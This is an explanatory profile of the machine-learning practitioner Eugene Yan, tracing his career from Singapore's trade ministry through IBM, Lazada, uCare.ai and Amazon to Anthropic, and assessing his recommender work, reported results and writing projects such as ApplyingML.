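# Eugene Yan: from e-commerce data science to Amazon and Anthropic

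## Eugene Yan's career in outline and his entry into data science

Eugene Yan is a machine-learning practitioner and writer from Singapore. He led data science at Lazada, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia, worked on book recommendations and reading tools at Amazon from 2020 to 2025, and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2026. In machine learning, a program learns a pattern from past examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer, and applies it to new cases. People in the field know Yan best for how he writes about this work, according to *Eugene Yan and the Art of Writing about Science*, a profile Amazon Science published in August 2021, while he worked at Amazon.

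Yan spent much of his career on recommender systems, software that chooses which items, such as products or books, to show a person. Since 2023 he has worked increasingly on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. In both fields, a model can score well on its developers' own data but do little for its users. The standard check on a recommender is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a system and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference in purchases must come from the versions rather than the shoppers. For language models, developers write evals, which are repeatable tests of how well a model, or a product built on one, does a defined task. An eval for a summariser might count the sentences in each summary that the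 original document does not support. Throughout his career, Yan has been concerned with checks of this kind and has published practical knowledge that research papers leave out.

Nearly everything on record about Eugene Yan's career comes from Yan himself, who has described it at least half a dozen times in essays, interviews and a university application. His accounts agree on the main events but differ in emphasis and, at one point, in the order of events. The order matters for his explanation of his success.

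### Timeline and job titles

*About* gives dates for Yan's jobs from IBM onwards. The dates for his time at the ministry come from an older copy of his website, which still lists Amazon as his current employer.

| Years | Employer | Position | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | Ministry of Trade and Industry, Singapore | Investment analyst | Investment and trade agreements |
| 2013–2015 | IBM | Data analyst, then data scientist | Dashboards, job-demand forecasts, job recommendations |
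| 2015–2018 | Lazada | Data scientist; vice president from 2017 | Product ranking and classification |
| 2018–2019 | uCare.ai, a health-technology start-up | Data science lead | Disease and hospital-cost prediction |
| 2020–2025 | Amazon | Applied scientist; principal from 2025 | Book recommendations, language-model products |
| 2026– | Anthropic | Member of technical staff | Safe and reliable AI systems |

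Yan left IBM in 2014 according to the current list and in 2015 according to the older one. The 2015 date fits the rest of the record better, because Lazada made its offer after a talk he gave in June 2015, and he was still hesitating to leave IBM when the offer came.

The current list also gives Yan's title for all of 2020–2025 as "Principal Applied Scientist", which is shorthand, because he started at Amazon at a lower level. He moved from L5 to L6 on the company's internal scale in the first quarter of 2022 (Yan, *2022 in Review & 2023 Goals*) and was promoted to principal in 2025 (Yan, *2025 Year in Review*).

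A data scientist uses statistics and machine learning on an organisation's records, either to answer a question or to build a feature. An applied scientist at Amazon also does some of the work of a researcher and a software engineer. In *CareerFair* (2020), Yan lists the job's tasks as reading the research literature, exploring data, experimenting on past data, building prototypes, writing and reviewing the code that runs in the live product, and launching A/B tests. He warns that two people with the same title can spend their days quite differently; he spent most of his on prototyping and development. Yan's title at Anthropic, "member of technical staff", is even vaguer. Liu, who co-founded the software company Slab and was its chief technology officer, has the same title there, so it is a poor guide to what someone does or how senior they are.

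### From trade agreements to IBM

In *Towards Data Science*, Yan recalls having no early plan to become a data scientist. He studied psychology at Singapore Management University because he was curious about how people perceive, decide and behave. He hoped to become an organisational psychologist and help people be more productive and happier at work, but he found no openings for new graduates.

The degree was more quantitative than its name suggests. Yan's *I'm going back to school* (2016) reprints his application essays for a later master's degree. In it, he reports that he graduated top of his cohort, trained in advanced statistics and experimental design, and worked as a research assistant to two professors. For his thesis, he used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with another. He found that competition improved the performance of people who see success as beating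 others, but not of those who see it as mastering a skill.

Yan's first job was at the trade ministry. His February 2020 essay *My Journey from Psych Grad to Leading Data Science at Lazada*, published almost five years after Lazada hired him, is the fullest account of what followed. He had expected to use data to advise on which countries and industries to invest in, but the work was mostly negotiation and legal text, and he got bored. He told Amazon Science that he came to envy the colleagues in commodities who spent their days with numbers and spreadsheets.

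Yan began taking free online courses out of curiosity, studying statistics, SQL (a language for querying databases) and R (a programming language for statistics). In *DataTalksClub*, he says he took 20 to 30 courses in total. IBM was then hiring a group of mid-career professionals to train for data jobs, and Yan applied without much hope. The interviewers asked about statistics, SQL and R, most of which he had learned from the courses. After two years at the ministry, he accepted IBM's offer and took a 33% pay cut.

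Of the 20 people in the IBM cohort, 18 had technical degrees, including ten with PhDs. The other two were an economics graduate and Yan. Yan guesses that IBM took him because the courses had brought him up to the minimum technical standard, his government experience was useful for a consultant, and he had some luck.

He spent the first year as a junior consultant, building dashboards for supply chains and collecting Twitter posts about clients' brands. According to the host's notes for a Datacast podcast interview, he also worked on detecting money laundering for banks. In the second year he moved to IBM's workforce analytics team, where he forecast which jobs the company would need and used the forecasts in a system that recommended in-demand roles and skills to its own employees. It was his first recommender, and the work was close to what he had wanted to do as a psychologist.

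It is hard to tell how well the project worked. In the 2016 essays, Yan credits it with reducing attrition, the rate at which employees leave. In an interview that xskill reposted, he describes lower attrition as one of its goals. He gives no figure in either place, and IBM has not published any confirmation.

Yan's psychology degree, which had made him the odd one out on his first day, got him the internal job on that team a year later. In *Datacast Podcast* (September 2020), his write-up of the Datacast interview, he explains that the hiring manager wanted somebody with a psychology background and that he was the only one in his cohort who had one.

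### The Kaggle contest and Lazada's offer

While at IBM, Yan taught himself Python and took classes in machine learning. To practise, he entered a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort products into nine categories using data from the Otto Group, a retailer. They received roughly 62,000 products labelled with the correct category, to train their models, and 144,000 without labels. The data for each product consisted of 93 numbers, with no title, description or picture.

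For each unlabelled product, a contestant's model had to assign a probability to each of the nine categories. The scoring rule, multi-class log loss, averages −ln(p) over all products, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct category. The loss for a product is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3, more than twenty times as much, when p is 0.1. Because the rule penalizes confident mistakes severely, a contestant has to get the probabilities right as well as the top choice.

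Towards the end, Yan teamed up with another competitor, Weimin. Their final entry was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. It used gradient-boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of adjustable connections. The pair finished 85th of 3,514 teams, in the top 3%. Yan (2015) recorded the result in *DataScience SG Meetup* in the month of the talk.

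According to the same post, Yan had volunteered to present the entry at a data-science meet-up in Singapore on a Saturday afternoon in June 2015, and the lecture room was full. (According to the 2020 essay, more than 80 people attended.) For about 45 minutes, he and Weimin explained the scoring rule, how they had tested their models, how they had built new variables from existing ones, and what the winning teams had done.

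Lazada, which had launched in 2012 with backing from the German firm Rocket Internet, was also struggling to put products into the right categories, but on a far larger scale. One member of its three-person data team was in the audience. As Yan tells it, the company then invited him for a "chat", where he went through the presentation for John Berns, the head of data science, and Klemen Drole, the chief information officer. The team took him to lunch. Yan adds on DataTalksClub that they asked how he would handle listings in Vietnamese, Indonesian and English. He went home unsure whether he had just been interviewed, and Lazada offered him a job the next day. His family and closest friends thought the move was risky.

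### The Georgia Tech master's degree

Yan kept studying after he had the job. One project from these years, which he still calls his favourite, was a classifier that used data from Amazon's shop to assign products to thousands of categories based on their titles alone. Yan reports that the correct category was among its top three predictions 96.5% of the time. He recalls that putting it online for anyone to use showed him how little he knew about cloud computing and running a live service.

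In 2016 Yan was admitted to the Georgia Institute of Technology's online master's course in computer science, which he started in January 2017 while working at Lazada. He writes in *Georgia Tech OMSCS FAQ* (2020) that he enrolled because most of his skills came from self-study and work, and he lacked the fundamentals. The degree took nine terms, at an average of more than 20 hours a week, and cost about US$8,000. He took one course per term in all but one. He had already moved to uCare.ai when he graduated in 2019; in his 2016 essays, he had named healthcare as the field he meant to enter after the degree.

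The skill Yan values most from the course is turning research papers into working code. He estimates that he got two to five times as many interviews per application with the degree as in earlier job searches, but notes that he didn't run an A/B test by sending out two versions of his CV. That caveat deserves more weight than he gives it, because he had also become a vice president at Lazada between those searches, and recruiters might well have called him back for that alone. Yan thinks qualifications have almost no correlation with job performance and regrets that recruiters ask for them.

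### Self-study, results, communication and luck

In the February 2020 essay, Yan attributes his rise to continuous self-study, delivering useful results, and communicating well. Self-study got him into the field. He asked his boss and other senior people at Lazada why he then advanced past better-qualified colleagues. He reports that they told him he created three times as much measurable value as an average data scientist, and that colleagues without technical training could understand him. The essay does not show how anyone arrived at the threefold figure.

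Yan gives luck a small part in that essay. Seven months later, on the podcast, he called it "pure luck" that Lazada had the problem he had just spoken about, and said he was also lucky that IBM had wanted a psychologist. He does not mention luck in the 2016 application essays. Each version suits its audience, and they could all be true.

The discrepancy over communication is more serious. Yan asked several data scientists he admired which skill mattered most, and most of them said communication, which he found hard to believe. In the essay, this happens after his first few projects at Lazada. On DataTalksClub, Yan places it earlier and says he resolved to spend a year writing and speaking whenever anyone asked, a year that included the Kaggle talk. Practising communication helped him get into Lazada if the DataTalksClub version is right, but can only have helped him after he joined if the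 essay is right.

Some links in the story are nonetheless well supported. It is hard to doubt that the talk led to the offer, since a post from the time confirms the talk, Lazada urgently needed exactly that skill, and the interview consisted largely of the same slides. Without the online courses, he would probably have failed IBM's technical questions. A careful first-hand account is decent evidence for claims like these about what happened to one person.

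A single career cannot establish that self-study, results and communication bring success in general. One would need to know how many people took 20 online courses and never got an interview, or what became of the other 19 recruits at IBM. About a hundred teams finished in the top 3% of the Otto contest. Weimin had the same ranking as Yan and spoke alongside him that Saturday, but Yan's essay traces only his own path to Lazada.

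## Ranking, recommendation and cost prediction at Lazada, uCare.ai and Amazon

Yan's first project at Lazada was to sort products into categories, as he had in the Kaggle contest. The contest's products never changed, and his work ended when he submitted his predictions. Lazada, by contrast, had a couple of hundred million products in thousands of categories. The classifier had to respond quickly because staff and outside sellers were waiting for its answers, Yan recalls, and the team had to keep retraining and checking it. He delivered it in a couple of months, with help from the company's data engineers and more than ten hours of his own time each weekend.

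Yan later wrote in *DATAx* (2019) that winning Kaggle entries are complex ensembles that take days to train and are very different from production systems. He learned how large that difference can be on his next project, to Lazada's detriment.

### Product ranking and the failed A/B test

The project grew out of e-mail recommendations that two senior data scientists were working on. Many customers had done too little on the site to show what they liked, which is known as the cold-start problem. Yan volunteered to rank all products by their past clicks and purchases and by details such as price and ratings, so that these customers could at least receive the top ones. Senior management liked the plan and asked him to rank products across the entire website. His first scripts took two hours to process a day's data, or two and a half days for a month's. He switched to Spark, a system that spreads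 work over many computers, which he had studied in free online courses.

The ranking model gave each product a score, which set its place on category and search pages. Yan explains that it learned from past clicks, additions to the basket and purchases, and that the team could optimize it for conversion (the share of visitors who buy), revenue, new customers or a blend. The choice can change the order of products. If 4 in 100 people who see a $5 phone case buy it, and 1 in 100 who see a $300 phone buy it, ranking for conversion puts the case first, but ranking for revenue puts the phone first because it brings in $3 per view against the case's 20 cents.

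Products at the top get more clicks, which keep them there. To give new products a chance, the team looked for things that customers searched for but could not find, and ranked new products of that kind higher. It ranked products lower if their reviews revealed counterfeits, poor quality or late delivery. Yan intended his presentation of the system in *Strata x Hadoop 2016* for Lazada's sellers, who could then earn a better position by treating customers well.

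After a couple of months, Yan started the first A/B test of the ranking. A few days later, his boss messaged him to ask why the test had lost millions in revenue the week before (Yan doesn't give the currency). Within hours he had several hypotheses and a plan for testing them, and about two weeks later he launched another test. The next rounds had positive results.

Yan credits the recovery to fresher data on browsing and sales and to a simpler model that overfitted less. A model overfits when it picks up chance patterns in past data that do not recur. This is hard to notice from the data used to build the model, because an overfitted model matches that data especially well. Other A/B tests also cost Lazada money, and Yan told Datacast that he had lost count of them and that his colleagues let him fix them.

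Lazada also used A/B tests to settle a disagreement with its category managers, who wanted to keep moving products up the rankings by hand. This could be useful, since a manager knows that a new flagship phone will sell before it has any clicks. But Yan says in *Big Data & Analytics Summit* (2018) that too much manual boosting lowered click and conversion rates. The team used the tests to set a limit on how many products managers should boost, and Yan hints that the limit was far below 100.

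Yan (2018), in *INSEAD Lunchtime Talks*, reports that the ranking raised conversion by 3–8% and revenue by 5–20%, while his newsletter's sign-up page gives 5–20% for both. The 2018 figures are more believable because they date from closer to the work and separate the two measures; the other version looks like a shortened copy. If conversion rose by 8% and revenue by 20% on the same number of visits, the average order must also have grown by about 11%. Both sets of figures are Yan's own, and neither source gives a baseline or the length of the tests. He also reports that automatic classification of customer reviews cut the labour involved by more than 90% and saved a five-figure sum each month.

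Yan was promoted twice within a year. He became a senior data scientist some time after the ranking success, and then a vice president leading a team of more than 12. By his account, his bosses wanted him to teach the team to deliver results and communicate as he did. With business colleagues, he had stopped talking about "recall" and "mean squared error" and instead talked about fraud caught and late deliveries avoided. He also believes the failed test and the equally public recovery that followed raised the data team's standing.

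As vice president he had to stop building systems himself, which he says made his contribution harder to measure. One of his main tasks was to move the team's systems onto the platform of Alibaba, which had bought Lazada in 2016. The team had nine months to do it, and the documentation was in Mandarin, which half of them could not read.

### Estimating hospital bills at uCare.ai

At uCare.ai, Yan led the team that built a system for Parkway Pantai, a private hospital group, to estimate a patient's total bill before admission. Singapore's health ministry requires such estimates. Parkway had based its estimates on bills from the previous two years, according to Koh's *Parkway Pantai hospitals launch AI-powered predictive hospital bill estimation system in Singapore* (2018). The new system also used the patient's age, medical condition, earlier visits and other illnesses, such as diabetes. It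 went live in November 2018 and served four hospitals.

In a February 2021 conference talk, Yan described how the system worked. The hospitals periodically sent encrypted records of patients, doctors and cases to uCare.ai, which checked and cleaned the data and used it to train the models. When a patient was about to be admitted, hospital staff used the same screen as before, but the cost estimate now came from uCare.ai's model. The company logged each prediction to check and improve the model's performance.

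Yan first trained one model on data from all the hospitals, expecting it to learn how they differed. A separate model for each hospital had much lower error, probably because prices, specialties and doctors varied so much. He got ideas for other improvements by watching nurses and counter staff make estimates and noting their rules of thumb.

To avoid overestimating the model's accuracy, Yan trained it on earlier visits and tested it on later ones, which is how the system would have to work in practice. The usual method is to set aside a random part of the data for testing and train on the rest. But many patients had been to hospital more than once, so a random split could have let the model use a patient's 2018 visit to predict the bill from 2017.

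He reports that the new system cut mean absolute error by 55% and root mean squared error by 60%. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whether too high or too low. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. If a system is wrong by $1,000 on four bills and by $6,000 on a fifth, its mean absolute error is $2,000 and its root mean squared error is about $2,830. Cutting only the $6,000 miss, to $2,000, would lower the first measure by 40% and the second by 55%. The slightly larger fall in Yan's second figure therefore suggests that the worst misses shrank most.

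The best-known figure for the system is a rise in the accuracy of estimates from 23% to 82%, which Navarro reports in *Keeping a close AI on the future*, a 2020 article for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Koh's description suggests that 82% accuracy means estimates missed the final bill by 18% on average. If so, the average error fell from 77% to 18%, a reduction of about three quarters, which is larger than Yan's 55%.

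Both can be true, because a percentage error depends on the size of the bill. In the invented example, if all five bills were $10,000, the average miss would be 20% and the "accuracy" 80%. If the $6,000 miss were on a $60,000 bill, every miss would be 10% and the "accuracy" 90%, with the same errors in dollars. The hospital figures are consistent if the new system improved most on small bills. Koh goes too far in concluding that all patients would eventually get estimates within 18% of the bill, since some misses can be much larger than the 18% average.

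The figures are also not fully independent. IMDA had accredited uCare.ai and was profiling it as a success, and Koh's *Parkway Pantai to offer fixed prices for certain medical procedures* reports the 82% as the company's claim. Parkway's later pricing is better evidence. After a year with the system, it offered fixed prices for six common operations, including removal of the gallbladder, thyroid and tonsils. The hospital bears the loss if a fixed price is too low, so Parkway must have had some confidence in the estimates, at least for routine surgery.

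Besides reducing error, Yan's team deliberately leaned towards overestimates, because a patient who owes $10,000 is worse off expecting $8,000 than expecting $12,000. Yan reports fewer underestimates, though not how many fewer, and says hospital administrators told him that complaints had almost disappeared. He credits data engineers with encrypting and moving the records, and other engineers with putting the models into service and running the computers. He estimates that machine learning was only about 20% of the effort.

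### Book recommendations at Amazon

At Amazon, Yan worked on search and book recommendations. A shop with millions of books cannot run a slow model on all of them each time a customer opens a page. Many recommenders therefore work in two stages, as Yan explains in *System Design for Recommendations and Search* (2021). Retrieval quickly cuts the millions of items to a few hundred candidates, usually by turning each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items, and finding the nearest ones. Ranking then orders the candidates with a slower model, which can use the customer's history, the price or the time of day.

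A shop can do all this overnight and store a list for each customer, or do it while the customer is browsing. Yan thinks the overnight batch is good enough for most purposes. It is cheaper, and if the computation fails, customers still see yesterday's list. In *Real-time Machine Learning For Recommendations* (2021), Yan illustrates the case for real-time recommendations with someone who usually buys clothes but today needs a monitor. By the time the overnight list is updated, this customer may have bought one from a competitor. Real-time recommendations also suit new customers, since a shop knows nothing about them until their first click.

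Yan took up the same question in September 2022, in a keynote at a workshop of RecSys, a research conference on recommender systems. *RecSys 2022 Keynote* (Yan, 2022) illustrates the advantages of real-time systems with three from Amazon Books: real-time retrieval, which picks candidates based on what a customer has done in the current session; ranking with bandits; and recommendations in search, which can suggest books beyond those that match the words typed.

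Few results are available for these systems. Yan promises "high-level results" in his abstract in the workshop proceedings (Yan, 2022, in *Online Recommender Systems*), but neither the proceedings nor his write-up includes any figures. He also posted a recording of the talk. His written accounts describe what he built at Amazon Books, but not how much it changed what customers bought or read.

### Bandits

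A bandit is a method that balances showing items known to do well against trying items with little data. Suppose a new book has 1 click in 10 views (10%) and an old one has 800 in 10,000 (8%). A system that always shows the book with the higher click rate will start with the new one, even though ten views are very weak evidence. If the next three views bring no click, the new book's rate drops to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, and the system goes back to the old book and may never try the new one again.

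Yan's *Bandits for Recommender Systems* (2022) describes several solutions. In Thompson sampling, the system keeps a range of plausible click rates for each book, draws one at random from each range and shows the book with the higher draw. The range is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters can be the numbers of views with and without a click. For the old book, Beta(800, 9,200) is narrow, and nearly all draws fall between 7.5% and 8.5%. For the new book, Beta(1, 9) runs from almost zero to above 30%. The chance that a draw from it exceeds 8% is 0.92⁹, or about 47%, so the system shows the new book nearly half the time. After the three views without a click, the system still shows it 37% of the time. If the new book has 60 clicks after 1,000 views, the system shows it only about 1% of the time.

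Another method, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each book's click rate and shows the book with the highest total. A common bonus is √(ln t / n), where t is the number of views so far for all books and n is the number for this one. With these figures, the bonus is 0.96 for the new book and 0.03 for the old, so UCB shows the new one. But UCB keeps making the same choice until new clicks are processed, while Thompson sampling varies its choices. In a simulation by Yahoo, UCB did better than Thompson sampling when updates arrived after 10 minutes and worse when they took 30 or 60.

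The post also describes how Twitter compared bandits that explored with a model that always chose the ad with the highest predicted click rate. The model was better at picking out clicked ads in a standard set of stored data, but the bandits had higher click rates. Stored data covers only what an earlier system chose to show, so a recommender can score well on it by repeating that system's choices. Yan's examples come from Twitter, Yahoo, Deezer and other companies, and he does not describe the bandit he built for Amazon Books.

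### The semantic-ID prototype

In September 2025 Yan published a personal project, *Training an LLM-RecSys Hybrid for Steerable Recs with Semantic IDs*. Conventional recommenders learn from what customers do but can't follow requests in plain English. A language model can follow them but lacks information about what the shop sells, so Yan tried to get both abilities in one model by giving it a vocabulary for products.

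He used public data on video games and accessories from Amazon's shop. After he dropped products with very short titles or descriptions, 66,000 were left. He also had the purchase histories of about 79,000 customers, and half of those histories had five items or fewer. He used another language model to tidy the descriptions.

The vocabulary consists of semantic IDs, short sequences of tokens that describe an item and replace its arbitrary number. Yan took the method from earlier research. It turns a product's description into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and then approximates the embedding in steps. If the embedding were just the number 74, the first step would pick the nearest of 0, 50 and 100, which is 50, leaving 24. The second would pick the nearest of −20, 0 and 20, which is 20, leaving 4, and so on. Each choice becomes one token and adds finer detail, so similar products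 tend to share their first tokens.

Yan's version had three steps with 256 choices each. During training, the program adjusted the choices to rebuild the original embedding from the tokens as closely as possible. A second part of the loss kept the encoder's output and the choices close together. About 89% of products got a unique ID, and Yan added a fourth token to tell the rest apart.

He tested the IDs by training two versions of SASRec, a small conventional model that predicts a customer's next item from earlier ones. One used ordinary item numbers, and the other generated semantic IDs token by token. In each test, the model ranked the item the customer actually chose against 500 others picked at random.

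| Measure | Item numbers | Semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item in the top 10 | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| NDCG@10 (more credit for higher places in the top 10) | 0.154 | 0.114 |
| Median rank of the correct item | 41 | 79 |

Random guessing among the 501 items would put the correct one in the top ten only 2% of the time, so the semantic IDs carried useful information, though ranking 501 items is much easier than searching all 66,000. The model using semantic IDs still did worse than the one using plain item numbers, despite having a larger network, and it needed four predictions per item. Semantic IDs probably help with new products, because shared tokens let the model use what it has learned about similar ones, but Yan left a proper study of that for later.

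For the chat model, Yan took Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with about 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and added 1,027 tokens to its vocabulary. He prepared 4.2 million training conversations in which the model had to match IDs to descriptions, predict the next purchase or explain how products were related. He first trained only the layers that handle tokens, for 1,000 steps, to give the new tokens some meaning. Then he trained the whole model with three passes through the conversations.

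Yan had expected the chat model to fail and was astonished when it could suggest Xbox games similar to a Zelda game. In the example he printed, it recommended *Fallout: New Vegas* and two *Halo* games. All three are for an Xbox console, but the *Halo* games are shooters and not much like Zelda. The model could also explain its choices and invent names for bundles. Yan calls these checks "basic tests" and reports no score comparing the model with either version of SASRec. He accepts that it may be less accurate than a specialised recommender, but values it because customers can steer recommendations in their own words.

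YouTube uses the same approach in its live product. *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (Tandon, 2025) describes how the company adapted Google's Gemini models to retrieve and rank videos by semantic ID. Yan's prototype had no customers, so he could not A/B test whether shoppers find more of what they want by talking to it.

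## The website, ApplyingML and shared guides to applied machine learning

Yan published the semantic-ID prototype on eugeneyan.com, the website he has run since 2015. Through the site and several community projects, he tries to record what he calls "ghost knowledge," the things practitioners know about making machine learning work but rarely put in research papers.

### Ghost knowledge

MacIver (2020), in *We are surrounded by ghosts*, coined the term "ghost knowledge" after reading about "ghost theorems", results that mathematicians rely on although nobody has published a proof. MacIver defines ghost knowledge as knowledge that is easy to find out for people with trusted access to experts and very hard for everyone else. Most knowledge never gets past the experts because someone must think it worth writing down, a journal or website must accept it, and outsiders must be able to find and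 understand it. Companies also relearn many lessons without recording them.

Boykis (2021), in *The ghosts in the data*, applied the term "ghost knowledge" to data work. Her main example is collecting and cleaning data, which she says makes up most of any data project, though no textbook or course teaches it. She learned one such lesson in front of executives, when she realised she had forgotten to convert the times in her analysis to UTC, the world's standard time. Yan set up the code repository for ApplyingML, his own collection of ghost knowledge, about six weeks after her essay, according to the creation date in Ecosyste.ms' *applyingml*.

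Ghost knowledge differs from both research results and tutorials. Suppose a marketplace wants a model to sort its products into categories. A research paper might report how accurately a new classifier sorted a standard set of labelled products, with evidence that others can check. A tutorial might explain how to train an existing classifier on clean data. A reader of both might still not know that sellers deliberately choose the wrong category to pay a lower commission, which spoils the labels the model learns from. Yan warns of this in *The First Rule of Machine Learning* (2021). Such a warning can save a team months of work, but the practitioner's word is often the only evidence readers have for it.

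### The website and its readers

Yan's first post, in September 2015, was a report for DataKind, which matches volunteer data scientists with charities. He says in *The Importance Of Writing In A Tech Career* that he volunteered to write it partly for the practice. In *Frequently Asked Questions about My Writing Process* (March 2025), he says he writes to learn a subject, to avoid answering the same question repeatedly, to disagree, and to meet people with similar problems.

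He starts with a bullet-point outline, headed by what he wants to share, why it is useful and for whom. He fills it in as he reads, turns it into prose, and writes the introduction and conclusion last. For a long piece, he reads five to ten papers and articles a week, spending an hour or two each weeknight, and works for up to eight hours a day at weekends.

While at Amazon, Yan avoided writing about his daily work and took technical details from public papers and articles, so his post on bandits relies on examples from other companies. This practice also limits how much ghost knowledge the site can hold.

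The early posts were mostly about courses, talks and careers. At the end of 2020, Yan noticed that subscribers were more likely to open his e-mails about machine learning and data science, so in 2021 he wrote more about how companies build machine learning systems, especially recommenders. He says he took popularity as a proxy for usefulness, though open rates are a weak proxy because people decide whether to open an e-mail before reading it.

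Yan's work and writing turned to language models in 2023. Managers at Amazon were asking how to adapt and test them, and he spent several weeks writing a guide that takes over an hour to read. To his surprise, some of the managers read it, and he reports that the organisation could then move on to harder questions.

In late 2026, Yan's homepage gave the site's size as 183 posts, 32 talks and 406,278 words. The size of the audience is less clear. The site advertises more than 11,800 readers who receive updates, while Yan's newsletter page advertises more than 7,500 subscribers, and he does not explain the difference. Yan also published these figures from Google search:

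| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times the site appeared in results) | 1.97 million | 3.39 million | +71% |
| Clicks | 56,500 | 42,200 | −25% |
| Clicks per impression | 2.9% | 1.2% | |
| Average position in results | 24.6 | 17.7 | |

At the 2024 click rate, the 2025 impressions would have brought about 97,000 visits. Yan is unsure why they brought fewer. He suggests that Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions above the search results, or searches by AI agents may add impressions without clicks. Agents would explain only the extra impressions, since their searches would not stop people from clicking. AI Overviews could also explain the lost clicks, because someone who has read the answer may not need the page. The totals also cannot rule out that interest in Yan's older posts faded.

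### ApplyingML and the other collections

Yan's most popular community project is applied-ml, a list of papers and articles in which companies describe the machine learning in their products. It dates from July 2020 and is on GitHub, where programmers share files and suggest changes to one another's work. According to the introduction in GitHub's *applied-ml*, a copy of the project, the list is meant to show how organisations framed their problems, which techniques worked and why, and sometimes which didn't. For example, one company might treat personalisation as a recommendation problem and another as a search problem. According to Star History's *eugeneyan/applied-ml*, the list had about 30,800 stars by November 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest rather than use.

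ApplyingML followed in 2021. In *Informal Mentors Grew into ApplyingML.com!*, Yan explains that most courses teach theory and their students finish without knowing how to apply it at work. The site collects papers, guides and interviews with more than two dozen practitioners. Contributors can fill in a copy of the interview template and submit it. The fixed questions make the answers easy to compare, but the format doesn't allow follow-up questions.

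One interview question was how the practitioner would approach an unfamiliar problem with machine learning. Boykis, then at Tumblr, answered that she would first try very hard to solve it without machine learning. Hamel Husain of GitHub recommended solving it by hand or with simple rules, because this forces people to get to know the data and gives them a fair baseline for judging a model. Adam Laiacano of Spotify suggested a few if/else rules and added that everybody gives this advice. His interview also covered his move to a platform team, which builds tools for other teams (Laiacano, 2021, *Applying ML*).

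Three smaller projects also began as practical aids:

- **Design documents.** Yan, in *Key themes in my work*, lists a template for machine-learning design documents. A team uses such a document to set out its method and implementation, so that colleagues can find problems before anyone builds the system.
- **Open-LLMs.** This is a list of openly available language models that companies may use commercially. It began in 2023 with a question that had no clear answer, Yan recalls, and other people contributed eight changes.
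- **Paper club.** Members of a paper club read and discuss research together, in this case weekly. Yan published a reading list on language models, with one sentence on each paper, and a guide to starting a club and leading its discussions.

Yan also started an online meet-up in 2022. It held seven sessions that year, with 40 to 80 people at each, according to his *2022 in Review & 2023 Goals*. He saw the meet-up, like ApplyingML, as part of his habit of "surfacing ghost knowledge".

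### The six-author guide of 2024

In 2024 Yan wrote *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* with Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye, Husain, Jason Liu and Shreya Shankar. The idea came up in a group chat, and the six writers pooled lessons from their own products, consulting and research. Yan combined the contributions and did much of the editing. The technology publisher O'Reilly released the guide, and all six presented it in the closing keynote of the AI Engineer conference that year.

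The guide gives advice at three levels. The tactical part covers writing prompts, supplying the model with relevant documents and checking its output. The operational part covers running a product day to day, including managing its data, model changes and team. The strategic part covers what a company should build, and warns against training a model before knowing whether customers want the product.

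Some of the tactical advice worked around weaknesses in the models of the time. One recommendation was to split a long prompt into small ones that each did one thing, which matters less as models get better at following long instructions. The warning against training a model too early depends less on how good the available models are.

### Should data scientists work end-to-end?

Yan's *Unpopular Opinion* (August 2020) is an argument against splitting data work among specialists. An "end-to-end" data scientist finds a problem, solves it with data and checks the result, doing whatever jobs this requires. Yan's case has four premises:

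1. The cause of a problem often lies outside the model. When fewer visitors buy, a manager may ask for a better search algorithm although the real cause is fraudulent products or late data.
2. Handing work from one specialist to the next takes time. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to coordinate, so 7 people have 21 pairs and 21 people have 210.
3. Teams cannot fully design a data product in advance. They learn by trying things, and every delay between attempts slows the learning.
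4. People who share a task feel less responsible for the outcome.

The second premise is weaker for small teams. Yan counts six links between an engineer, a data scientist and a machine-learning engineer, but his formula gives three. To support the fourth premise, he cites the 38 witnesses who supposedly watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and did nothing, a story that later research has largely discredited. He also cites experiments in which people pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone.

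The third premise has better support. It comes from a Stitch Fix (2019) essay by Eric Colson, the clothing company's chief algorithms officer. Colson compares teams of specialists to a pin factory, where dividing the work is efficient because everyone knows what a pin is, but a data team is still finding out what to make. Yan adds an example from IBM, where a database specialist had no time to test Yan's idea for speeding up the job recommender. Yan tested it himself and reports that it cut the running time by 90%.

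Yan allows for exceptions. Some people want to specialise or have no interest in dealing with customers, and in advertising or automated trading an improvement of 0.01% can justify an expert.

The strongest objection came from the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen, who had once recommended a similarly wide range of skills. Huyen (2021) agrees that hand-offs cause delays and finger-pointing. But she thinks it unreasonable to expect data scientists to master infrastructure such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, because it takes time away from their work with data. She thinks they can own a whole project only if good tools hide the infrastructure from them.

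Yan had already conceded much of this. A couple of months after publishing his post, he added that data scientists need to be able to use the tools but not to set them up, just as a pilot doesn't need to build the plane. Stitch Fix's generalists also relied on a platform that handled the infrastructure for them. So the dispute is mainly about companies where someone has to do that work without such a platform. Yan doesn't explain how to tell whether a data scientist there would save more time on hand-offs than they would lose on infrastructure. In *Why Should ML Engineers Learn Kubernetes?*, Husain says data scientists shouldn't have to learn Kubernetes, but he has often needed it to find out why something broke.

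### Starting without machine learning

In September 2021 Yan turned the advice from the ApplyingML interviews into a principle: start without machine learning. He argued that machine learning needs plenty of data, a reliable way of processing it and good labels, which a new project may lack, and that simple rules often work well. Walmart, for example, put products in its ring category if their titles contained words such as "wedding band". Yan added that even if a model later replaces the rules, they provide a baseline and can produce rough labels for training it.

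Yan builds on the first rule in Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, which tells developers not to be afraid to launch a product without machine learning. As a rule of thumb, Google's engineers estimate that if machine learning would bring a 100% improvement, a simple rule will bring half of that. Yan gives no data for this estimate.

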